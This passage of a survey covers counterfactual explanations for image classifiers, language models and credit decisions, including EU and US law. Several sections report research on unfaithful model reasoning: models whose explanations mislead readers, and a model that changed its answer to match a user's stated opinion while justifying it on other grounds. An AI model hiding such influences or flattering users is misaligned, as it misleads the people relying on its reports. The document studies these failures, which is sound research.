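Wachter and colleagues' formula works on images if each pixel is treated as a feature. But Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* that the result may look exactly like the original to a person, as many adversarial examples do, or may not look like a real image at all. The single edge pixels that exposed the detector of fake handwritten digits were an exception, because that model's flaw did lie in single pixels.

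REVISE, one of the methods that Delaney and colleagues tested, searches through latent factors instead. It encodes the image I as a short list of numbers, and a generator G turns any such list z′ back into an image. The program minimizes:

*ℓ(b(G(z′)), t) + λ ‖G(z′) − I‖₁*

Here b is the classifier, t is the desired class, and ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from t. The second term adds up the pixel differences between the two images. This is the same trade-off that Wachter and colleagues use, but the program takes its small steps in z′. One step might close the loop of a handwritten digit, changing many pixels together in a way that looks like handwriting. But the generator redraws the whole image, so parts that don't matter to the classifier may change too. The search can also fail, as it did for 22% of handwritten digits in an earlier test that Delaney and colleagues cite.

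Delaney and colleagues also asked people to produce counterfactuals for misclassified digits and doodles. People made larger changes than the programs did, and their images were closer to typical members of the new class. The smallest change that alters a decision may therefore differ from the change a person would draw to explain it.

### Steering a diffusion model

Many newer methods for images use a diffusion model. As *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) explains, training starts with real images and adds random noise in small steps until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse these steps. Given a noisy image xₜ, it predicts the mean μ and covariance Σ of the slightly cleaner image that came before it, then draws that image from the resulting distribution. Repeating this turns pure noise into a realistic image.

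A classifier can steer the process through its gradient. At each step, the program replaces the mean μ with:

*μ + s Σ ∇ log p(target class | xₜ)*

Here s sets how strongly the program follows the gradient ∇. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, adapt this to produce a changed version of a particular photograph. In outline:

1. Add noise to the photograph, but only part of the way, so that its overall layout survives.
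2. Use the diffusion model to predict a slightly cleaner image.
3. Shift the prediction toward the target class, and also toward the original photograph.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise remains, then check that the classifier assigns the target class.

Less noise in step 1 keeps the result closer to the original but leaves less room for change. In step 3, an ordinary classifier's gradient often points toward changes that people can't see. Augustin and colleagues therefore use the gradient of a second classifier, trained to resist adversarial examples, because it points toward more visible changes. They adjust this gradient to lie within a cone around the gradient of the classifier they are explaining, so that each shift still raises that classifier's probability for the target class.

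The resulting pictures are realistic, but they depend partly on the second classifier. If the first classifier relied on an invisible noise pattern, this method could hide that reliance. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second classifier. Its method first locates the region of the image that matters most to the decision, then changes that region using an adversarial attack combined with a diffusion model.

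*Development and validation of an AI algorithm* describes a diffusion model that edits photographs of healthy retinas to look diseased by adding lesions, while preserving the blood vessels and other features that distinguish the patient. Eye specialists found the images realistic, but that doesn't establish what a classifier relies on, because a generator can also make realistic changes that don't affect the classifier's decision.

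### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to find out which image features five classifiers use to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two of the classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are smartphone apps for the public. DeepDerm and ModelDerm come from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC is a smaller version of the winning entry in a 2020 competition.

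The generator was a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It received a photograph and a target score for malignancy, and was trained to produce a realistic image that got the target score and from which it could roughly recover the original. An earlier version of the method had compared the generated images only with real images that got the target score. This rewarded the generator for copying everything typical of those images, including features that did not affect the classifier's score. DeGrave and colleagues compared the generated images with all real images instead, so that training rewarded changing a feature only if the change affected the score.

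They trained ten generators, one for each combination of five classifiers and two kinds of image: ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument. From each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Any change that the generator makes to every image appears in both versions, so comparing them helps avoid attributing that change to the classifier.

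After the researchers removed images with visible defects or the wrong classification, 192 originals remained, which gives 960 pairs for the five classifiers. Two dermatologists examined the pairs independently, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version it had classified as malignant. They first described the differences in their own words and later chose from a list based on those descriptions.

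| Difference between the two versions | Usual effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | more malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | sign of melanoma |
| More colors in the lesion | more malignant | sign of melanoma |
| Bluish-white veil over the lesion | more malignant, especially for SIIM-ISIC | sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | depends on the classifier | no established use |
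| Hair on the surrounding skin | more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in photographs | no established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | depends on the classifier | no established use |

The dermatologists noticed a darker lesion in most pairs, so the classifiers relied on a medically relevant sign. But the pinkness often covered the whole image, as it would if the lighting or the camera's color balance had changed. To test the effect of pinkness separately, DeGrave and colleagues shifted the color of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a fixed formula instead of a generator. DeepDerm gave pinker images lower malignancy scores and Scanoma gave them higher ones, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The researchers couldn't check most other attributes this way because no reliable method could add, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else.

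In ordinary photographs, the malignant versions consistently had darker surrounding skin. This was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. The generator may have been imitating darker skin or poorer lighting, but the two can't be told apart in the images. Either would be a problem, since cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately. Counterfactuals also helped explain individual errors. For example, Scanoma classified a harmless lesion as melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

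The method can miss features that are rare in the images, that the generator can't draw or that dermatologists don't notice. How often the dermatologists reported an attribute is therefore only a rough guide to its importance. The title of the journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), uses "inference" instead of the preprint's "reasoning".

### Rewriting text and checking the edit

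Martens and Provost's program explained a web page's classification by removing words from the page, which can leave broken sentences. Later methods rewrite the text instead. MiCE (minimal contrastive editing, 2021) masks some of the words and has a language model fill the gaps to suit the other class, looking for the smallest edit that changes the decision. Polyjuice, also from 2021, is a version of the language model GPT-2 trained to make a requested type of edit (Hong and Roth, 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*). General-purpose language models can now make such edits from an instruction.

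In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use this ability to investigate other language models. Their program, CHIVE, collects 30 responses to each of many prompts, and an investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior. It then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior occurs after each edit. One investigation costs about $1 to $2.

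In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a computer program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite the parameter names, randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this error in only 1 of 30.

This edit is informative because the renamed function does the same thing, so the correct answer stays the same. When the investigator tried other names, "upper" and "lower" also produced the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Together, the tests suggest that Gemma relied on names that sound like the limits of a range, rather than on some peculiarity of one pair of words.

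Editing one concept in a text can make the text inconsistent. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that an earlier method for editing one concept at a time produced medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients. A model's answer may then change because of the inconsistency rather than the edited concept. They instead use pairs of real records that differ in one or two features, which guarantees that both cases can occur. This works only where the data contain such pairs, and a pair that differs in two features doesn't show which one affected the answer.

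Karvonen and colleagues instead use language models to filter out edits that change several things at once, have no coherent explanation or give results that don't recur. They also allow for chance, because two sets of 30 responses to the same prompt typically differ by about 13 percentage points when a behavior occurs half the time. They count an edit as effective only if it changes the behavior's rate by at least 50 points, and as ineffective only if the change is at most 15 points.

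### Asking a model what would have changed its answer

Someone who uses a language model to assess a patient can ask it what would have led to a different assessment. The model might reply that it would have predicted a low risk of heart disease if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, tested such replies against the model's later answers and found that the replies' reliability varied with the model and the dataset.

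The check has to take place in a new conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) recognized in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* that a model may be influenced by its first answer and its own explanation if it can still see them. If the answer changes in the same conversation, the model may only be staying consistent with what it has just written.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, also measured how much larger a suggested change was than necessary. This requires knowing the smallest change that alters the model's answer, which is usually impossible for free text. They therefore wrote short descriptions of people and houses covering every combination of values in tables with two to four features. Each of the three datasets had fewer than 2,000 descriptions, so they could get the model's answer for all of them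 and find the nearest one to any given description that had a different answer.

They measured distance by dividing the change in each feature by that feature's range and averaging the results. Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and one floor costs less than $1.5 million. The prediction would change if the house had 4,000 square feet. The excess distance is the distance from the original house to the suggested one, minus the distance from the original to the nearest house that changes the prediction.

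| Suggested change | Does the prediction change? | Distance | Excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 square feet | no | 0.013 | not counted |
| 4,000 square feet | yes | 0.026 | 0 |
| 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors | yes | 0.726 | 0.700 |

When the researchers asked for a counterfactual without further conditions, the models usually gave one that worked but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always gave a valid counterfactual, but its average excess distance was 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. To get a house above $1.5 million, it suggested the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. That answer is correct but shows almost nothing about where the model's decision boundary lies.

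When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model found a smallest possible change when asked for one.

| Model | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 31.5 | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8 | 7.3 | 10.9 |
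| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 3.9 | 11.6 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 4.2 | 13.2 | 17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 20.7 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1 | 11.2 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 23.9 | 17.5 |

Of the causes Mayne and colleagues examined, the most likely is that the models didn't try to predict their own answers. In 30 samples of its written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B compared distances correctly but treated the decision as if some other model had made it. Instructions to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Poor arithmetic wasn't the cause, at least for the strongest models, since o3 always identified the closest of four houses when asked to. An unstable decision boundary wasn't the main cause either. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording.

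All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Size seems to help, since *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often suggested edits that changed their decisions. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear benefit from greater general ability on their task, which also required the edits to be small. The 2026 study found a similar conflict between small edits and successful ones. When prompts first asked a model for its reasons, its edits were smaller and looked more like human explanations, but they changed the decision less often.

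Testing each suggested edit once may not be enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers should account for this variation. Suppose a model answers "high risk" 60% of the time both before and after an edit. The edit has no effect, but if we ask once before and once after, the answers will differ in 48% of tests.

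### Predicting the answers to changed questions

Most explanations that language models give are not counterfactuals. A model may say, for example, that a patient's age put them at risk. Such an explanation still has testable implications for other cases. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) define counterfactual simulatability as whether an explanation enables people to predict the model's answers to changed questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. If it correctly says that they can't, its explanation was misleading about how it answers. Chen and colleagues found that the models' explanations often led to wrong predictions, and that more plausible explanations did not lead to better ones.

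When a model generates longer text, a reader can predict only some properties of the output. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model's explanation that a news summary should include the key event. From this, a reader can predict that the model's summary of an article about the opening of the Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't predict the exact wording.

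A good prediction doesn't prove that the explanation helped, because the reader might have guessed correctly without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore had five language models predict each answer with and without the explanation. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

*(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the explanation has produced 9 of the 30 possible points of improvement, or 30%. The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions about health, income, moral dilemmas and similar topics. Every model's explanations helped on average, producing between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement. Random variation in the models' answers accounted for only part of the remainder. Qwen3-32B's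 explanations produced 36% of the possible improvement, while always predicting the model's most likely answer would have produced 78%.

The figures vary widely by topic, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. Some explanations were also highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the principle that one should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

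Human readers may benefit less than these figures suggest. Hong and Roth had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be due to chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

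When language models made the predictions in Hong and Roth's study, explanations improved accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. These gains are not fully comparable with the human results because the language models, unlike people, could decline to guess. On the questions that people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so the model is a poor substitute for people in testing explanations.

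Counterfactual edits can also be used to evaluate tools that read a model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and had it predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behavior of Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. None of the three tools they tested improved its predictions. The tools often identified both the edited feature and the behavior, but almost never identified that the feature caused the behavior.

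### Training models to explain themselves better

A prediction test can also provide a training signal. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to improve their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In one version, they added a cue to each question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". The cue is easy to remove cleanly because the researchers put it there. The training has four steps:

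1. Get the model's answers to the question with and without the cue.
2. Have a second model read the reasoning from the version with the cue and predict the answer without it.
3. If the prediction is wrong, have the first model rewrite its reasoning until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Train the first model to produce reasoning that led to correct predictions and avoid reasoning that didn't.

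In a test on logic questions, the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b revealed 12% of the cases in which a cue had changed its answer before training, and 87% after, with false alarms in less than 3% of the other cases. The training doesn't stop a model from following cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and adds that they think it wasn't. Before training, the model mentioned this opinion but justified its agreement on other grounds. Afterward, it wrote that eating the donut was wrong by usual standards but that it was changing its answer to match the user's view.

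The improvement didn't extend to every kind of change. Training on cues in favor of an answer hardly helped with cues *against* one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. When Hase and Potts trained models on a wide range of related questions instead of cues, the second model's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of four datasets, this gain came from more predictable answers, not better reasoning. A large improvement on planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a model's explanations have become reliable in general.

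Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE's experiments to train Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict, after each response, whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed their behavior. This ability carried over to new kinds of prompts and to planted cues, neither of which was part of the training. The trained models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. The researchers also trained the models to write explanations in their own words. On new cases, these explanations helped weaker models predict the behavior but misled stronger ones with specific claims that were often wrong.

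A model might succeed at such predictions because it has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about their own behavior and on data about each other's. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other model predicted its own, so there was no sign of special access.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and the predictions got slightly worse. The model's own explanations achieved 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the possible improvement, or roughly one more correct prediction in 100.

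Both results make sense if what a model has learned about a topic shapes both its answers and its explanations. A model that gives great weight to chest pain when it assesses heart disease is also likely to mention chest pain in its explanation, even if it has no access to how it produced the answer. Another model that gives the same answer may weigh the symptoms differently, so its explanation is a worse guide to the first model's answer. But if the other model has been trained on many examples of the first one's behavior, as in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, it can also learn how the first one weighs the symptoms.

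## Use in decisions about people: legal duties and user experiments

A researcher can test an explanation by giving the model a changed input, but a rejected loan applicant usually can't, so what she learns depends on what the law requires the lender to tell her. In the European Union, people have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's highest court accepted in 2025 that it could be enough to tell them how different data would have changed the result. American lenders have to state their main reasons for refusing credit, but they don't have to say what would have changed the decision. Few researchers have tested whether counterfactual explanations help the people who receive them.

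### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

Wachter and colleagues wrote their 2017 article shortly before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, took effect. They proposed that an explanation should help people understand why they received a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better one from the same model. They thought the GDPR offered little support for any of these. A counterfactual explanation could serve all three aims, because none requires an account of the model's internal logic.

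Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a program makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 also entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A right to an explanation of the decision itself appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the non-binding preamble.

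Wachter and colleagues concluded that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They read Articles 13 and 14 as requiring a general notice before any decision, which a company could provide through a privacy statement or even standard icons. They thought Article 15, which people can use after a decision, required much the same information. On this reading, a bank could comply by listing the kinds of data it uses, saying why they are relevant, and warning that a low score may lead to a refusal.

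A counterfactual explanation gives an applicant more information than such a notice because it concerns her own case, which is why Wachter and colleagues claimed that counterfactuals "meet and exceed" the GDPR's requirements. They also expected companies to object less to counterfactuals than to other explanations, since a counterfactual reveals no other customer's data and little about the model. That is true of a single counterfactual, but two were enough to reveal the linear bank's entire rule. Their proposal also went beyond the law by asking organizations to give counterfactuals for favorable decisions as well as unfavorable ones, and for decisions in which a human took part.

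How much an explanation helps someone contest a decision depends on how the challenge is handled. Wachter and colleagues described four possible procedures and thought it unclear which of them courts and regulators would adopt.

| Who makes the new decision | Can an explanation of the old decision affect it? | Does Article 22 protect the person again? |
|---|---|---|
| a person who ignores the program's assessment | hardly | no |
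| a person who considers the program's assessment | yes | no |
| the program, after a person has checked the data and processing | yes | yes |
| the program alone | yes | yes |

In the first two rows, Article 22 doesn't protect people against the new decision, because a program no longer makes it alone. Someone who asks for human intervention may therefore have fewer rights against the new decision than against the original one.

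A counterfactual can expose a mistake in the data, but only if it mentions the feature that was recorded wrongly. Suppose the linear bank, which subtracts twice the debt from the income and requires a score of 20, has recorded an income of 24 and a debt of 8 for an applicant. It tells her that she would have got the loan with a debt of 2. If she repaid most of her debt last year and now owes only 2, she can see that the bank has the wrong figure. But suppose the debt is right and her income is really 36. She should still have got the loan, since 36 − 16 = 20, yet nothing in the explanation would lead her to check her income. To contest the decision, she also needs to see the data the bank used.

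### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled part of this dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked how the company had arrived at its assessment, the company gave her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

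CK couldn't learn from this answer what would have got her the contract, just as she couldn't have from an importance score. The answer may also have been false. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received indicated a very good credit standing, but the operator used a profile in which she counted as unable to pay €10 a month.

Another Austrian court had already ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company then provided nothing more, and the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that it had done its duty. CK sued again. The new court appointed an expert, who said that the company should disclose at least:

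- the personal data it had used about her;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let CK check the answer, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the European Union did not adopt this list, but held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure works and of its result in their case. Even if its model is complicated, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Giving only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people could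 not follow either.

Paragraph 62 comes closest to counterfactual explanations. The Court wrote that, for profiling like CK's, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it clear enough to tell her how far "a variation in the personal data" would have changed the outcome.

This permits a national court to accept such an answer but doesn't oblige companies to provide one. "Inter alia" means that other kinds of explanation may be acceptable. The Court didn't use the term "counterfactual explanation" or ask for the smallest change, several alternatives or changes that the person could make. The linear bank could tell its applicant that a debt of 2 would have been enough. It could also tell her that she was 12 points short, that each extra thousand of income adds one point and that each thousand less of debt adds two. Both statements describe how different data would have changed the result,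 and the second contains many counterfactuals.

A single counterfactual might still not meet the judgment's other requirements. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and "a debt of 2 would have been enough" doesn't tell her that the bank also considered her income. The Court treated the accuracy of the data separately, since Article 15 also entitles people to see the data themselves. In the earlier example, an applicant who received both the counterfactual and the recorded data could notice that her recorded income was wrong.

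The judgment confirms Wachter and colleagues' claim that a company can explain a decision without publishing its algorithm. It contradicts their view of the GDPR, in which they had found no explicit link between the information people receive and their right to contest a decision. The Court held that the main purpose of that information is to enable people to give their view and contest the decision. This makes it harder to defend an explanation that satisfies a customer but does not help her find a mistake.

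The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A company that wrongly tells a customer she has good credit could also give her a false counterfactual. CK could not have checked one herself, but an authority with access to the model could submit the changed data and check the resulting decision.

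### Decisions in which a person also takes part

Article 22 of the GDPR leaves a gap because many lenders have an employee make the final decision after seeing a program's score. The EU's AI Act covers some of these cases. Under the current wording of *Article 86*, published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people have a right to an explanation when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must then give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

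Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Customers would therefore normally rely on the GDPR if a program rejected them without human involvement, and on the AI Act if an employee rejected them after looking at a score. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes for the leasing industry.

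A counterfactual would cover only part of this duty. "The system would have recommended approval if your debt had been 2" identifies an important element of the decision, but the customer can't learn from it whether the employee could have overruled the system, or ever does. If the employee has discretion, only the system's recommendation is certain to have been different, because she might still have rejected the application.

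It isn't entirely clear when people can start to use Article 86 of the AI Act, because it applies from an earlier date than the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems, including the classification rules, because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For the group that includes credit scoring, those rules now apply from December 2, 2027. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, so it has applied since August 2026.

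A lender could argue that nobody can use Article 86's right to an explanation before December 2027, because none of the lender's systems will legally be high-risk until then. A customer could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list of systems in the law's third annex, and that legislators did not change the article's date when they changed others. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives both dates but doesn't list Article 86 separately.

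The right also depends on people knowing that they can ask. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organization, wants official guidelines to make organizations offer explanations without waiting for a request. It also wants people who receive no proper explanation to be able to file a formal complaint.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons and indicate the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. Lenders usually give up to four reasons from a standard list, such as card balances too high compared with the applicant's credit limits.

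Principal reasons identify what counted against the applicant, but not how much would have to change or whether one improvement would be enough. For example, both banks in the earlier comparison could send Ana the same accurate notice, "no guarantor; income too low", although a guarantor alone would be enough only at the first bank.

A counterfactual explanation would distinguish the two banks, but it can omit reasons that a list would include. If the first bank told Ana only that a guarantor would have been enough, she wouldn't learn that it also held her income and debts against her. She might want to know this, particularly if the bank has recorded either of them wrongly. A lender could state its principal reasons and then give a change in those features that would have led to approval. But sometimes the applicant can't make such a change. If the main reason for a refusal is an old default,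 for example, an achievable counterfactual would have to change other features.

### Features, actions and the choice of what to disclose

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan object that features are not actions, that changes in different features aren't comparable, and that someone has to choose which features to disclose. These objections apply to principal reasons as well as to counterfactuals, since both include some features and leave out others.

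"An income £15,000 higher" describes an entry on a form. An applicant might raise her income by changing jobs, working longer hours or renting out a room, and these can affect other entries differently. If the bank also considers how long she has been in her present job, changing jobs could get her the higher income and still lead to another rejection. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipated this problem and suggested calculating the effect of a change in income together with a change in career, so that the explanation describes a situation that could occur. Causal recourse methods develop the same idea further, but they require knowledge of how one feature affects another, which lenders seldom have.

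The objection about comparability applies to the usual ways of measuring distance. Scaling by the median absolute deviation or by percentiles weighs changes in debt against changes in income in the same way for every applicant. But a nurse who can take extra shifts would find it easier to raise income, while a pensioner with savings would find it easier to pay off debt, even if their applications were identical.

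In reply, Wachter and colleagues propose offering several counterfactuals and letting the person choose. They also list considerations that should affect the selection, such as what the person is capable of and which features can change. Offering a choice works reasonably well with two features but less well with dozens, when there can be hundreds of possible explanations. The lender then has to narrow them down, and to do this well it would have to ask about the applicant's health, family and plans. Many applicants would not want to tell a bank these things to learn why it had turned them down.

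Choosing what to disclose is the hardest of the three problems, because the lender makes the choice and the applicant can't see the alternatives. The research on cherry-picking showed that a company can avoid mentioning a feature such as sex without giving any false explanations. Disclosing more would make such omissions harder, but it would also make the model easier to copy or game.

One possible answer is for an authority to examine every counterfactual that a lender had available and the rule the lender used to choose among them, while the applicant still receives a short explanation. The authority could use the procedure that the Court of Justice created for trade secrets. The judgment doesn't require authorities to do this, and the review would cover only customers who complain or lenders that an authority decides to inspect.

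These objections undermine the idea that the nearest counterfactual is a neutral fact about a decision, one that a program can calculate and a lender can pass on. They do not show that counterfactual explanations are useless.

### How often researchers have tested explanations on people

Most evaluations of counterfactual methods measure distances, numbers of changed features and run times, rather than whether people understand the results. In a 2021 review, Mark Keane and others examined how often researchers had tested methods on users. Delaney and colleagues, who include Keane, report that 31% of the reviewed papers had done so. (They give the count as 36 of 127, which is 28%, so one of the figures must be wrong.) Only 7% of the papers had compared different methods with each other.

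More than 100 methods existed by 2022, and Delaney and colleagues write that all of them claimed to produce the plausible explanations that people need. Their designers had mostly relied on intuition. Many of the user studies that did exist had too few participants, unbalanced materials or unsuitable statistics, or described their designs too poorly for others to repeat them.

The better studies usually give separate groups of people different explanations of the same decisions and compare them with a group that receives none. Delaney and colleagues describe three:

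- Lim and others compared answers to "what if", "why not", "how to" and "why" questions. Every kind of explanation improved people's performance compared with none, but the "why not" answers, which are the counterfactual ones, did no better than the others.
- Dodge and others compared four kinds of explanation for biased and unbiased classifiers. Counterfactual explanations had the greatest effect on people's responses, although the study used only a small set of cases.
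- Warren and others used a simulated app that advises people on drinking and driving. People who received counterfactual explanations understood its predictions better than people who received no explanation.

Together, these results are decent evidence that a counterfactual explanation is better than none. They are weaker evidence that it is better than other explanations, which a regulator choosing between counterfactuals and principal reasons would need to know. A change in people's responses is also ambiguous, because an explanation can cause one by making people trust a biased classifier or by making them notice the bias.

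### Satisfaction and correct prediction

Asking people whether an explanation is helpful measures their satisfaction. To measure understanding, a researcher can show them new cases and ask what the model will decide. These measures can give different results. In Hong and Roth's study of language models, explanations made people much more confident in their predictions but hardly any more accurate.

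Counterfactual explanations could easily produce the same gap, because they are specific and sound like advice. Suppose a customer of the linear bank learns that she would have got the loan if she had owed 6 less. She may be satisfied, since the statement is true and tells her what to do. If a researcher then asks about a man with an income of 20 and a debt of 10, she might predict that cutting his debt by 6 would get him the loan too. But his score would then be only 12, which is too low for the loan. Her explanation described only one point on the decision boundary, so she would need the rule, or several more examples, to predict his result.

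Whether this counts as a failure depends on the explanation's purpose. A customer who only wants the loan doesn't need to predict anyone else's result, so a better test for her would be whether people who follow the advice later get approved. To test whether an explanation helps people contest a decision, a researcher could add errors to their recorded data and compare how many they find with and without the explanation. Predicting a model's decisions tests only the first of Wachter and colleagues' three aims, so good results on that test don't show that an explanation helps with the other two.

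### What people change when they write the explanation

In most user studies, people only receive explanations that a program has made. Delaney and colleagues object that this puts the system at the center and treats users as passive. They instead asked people to make counterfactuals for misclassified digits and doodles. As the earlier comparison of images showed, people made larger changes than the programs did, and their counterfactuals were closer to typical members of the correct class.

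The researchers connect this to a disagreement about what makes a counterfactual plausible to a person. Methods designed to find small changes, realistic inputs or typical members of the new class are each judged by a different measure, so a method can score well on its own measure and still produce something people find odd. Delaney and colleagues add that psychologists have rarely equated plausibility with similarity to the original case, and more often explain it as consistency with what a person already knows.

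Delaney and colleagues conclude that people *prefer* counterfactuals close to typical examples. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that people produce such counterfactuals, and people may not want to receive the kind of explanation they would produce. Someone who has to correct a badly drawn 9 will naturally draw a good one, which shows what they think a 9 should look like. But someone trying to find out why the classifier failed might learn more from the smallest visible change that would have corrected the classification.

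The result is also hard to apply to loans, because a larger change to an application may take years of saving, whereas a participant needs only a few more pen strokes to draw a larger correction. An applicant might find it more natural to hear about a typical approved customer, with an income of 50 and no debt, but she would probably also want to know that a debt of 2 would have been enough.

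## What the needed changes reveal about a model's reasoning

Whether the changes that would alter a model's decision also explain that decision depends partly on what an explanation is. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock hold that a causal explanation shows how changes in some variables would change the outcome. This relationship must be invariant under intervention, meaning that it still holds when someone changes the variables. Liu and Lorini claim that the usual explanations of classifiers, both abductive (AXps) and contrastive (CXps), rest on this idea. A bank's program fits it unusually well because it applies the same rule whatever anyone enters on the form.

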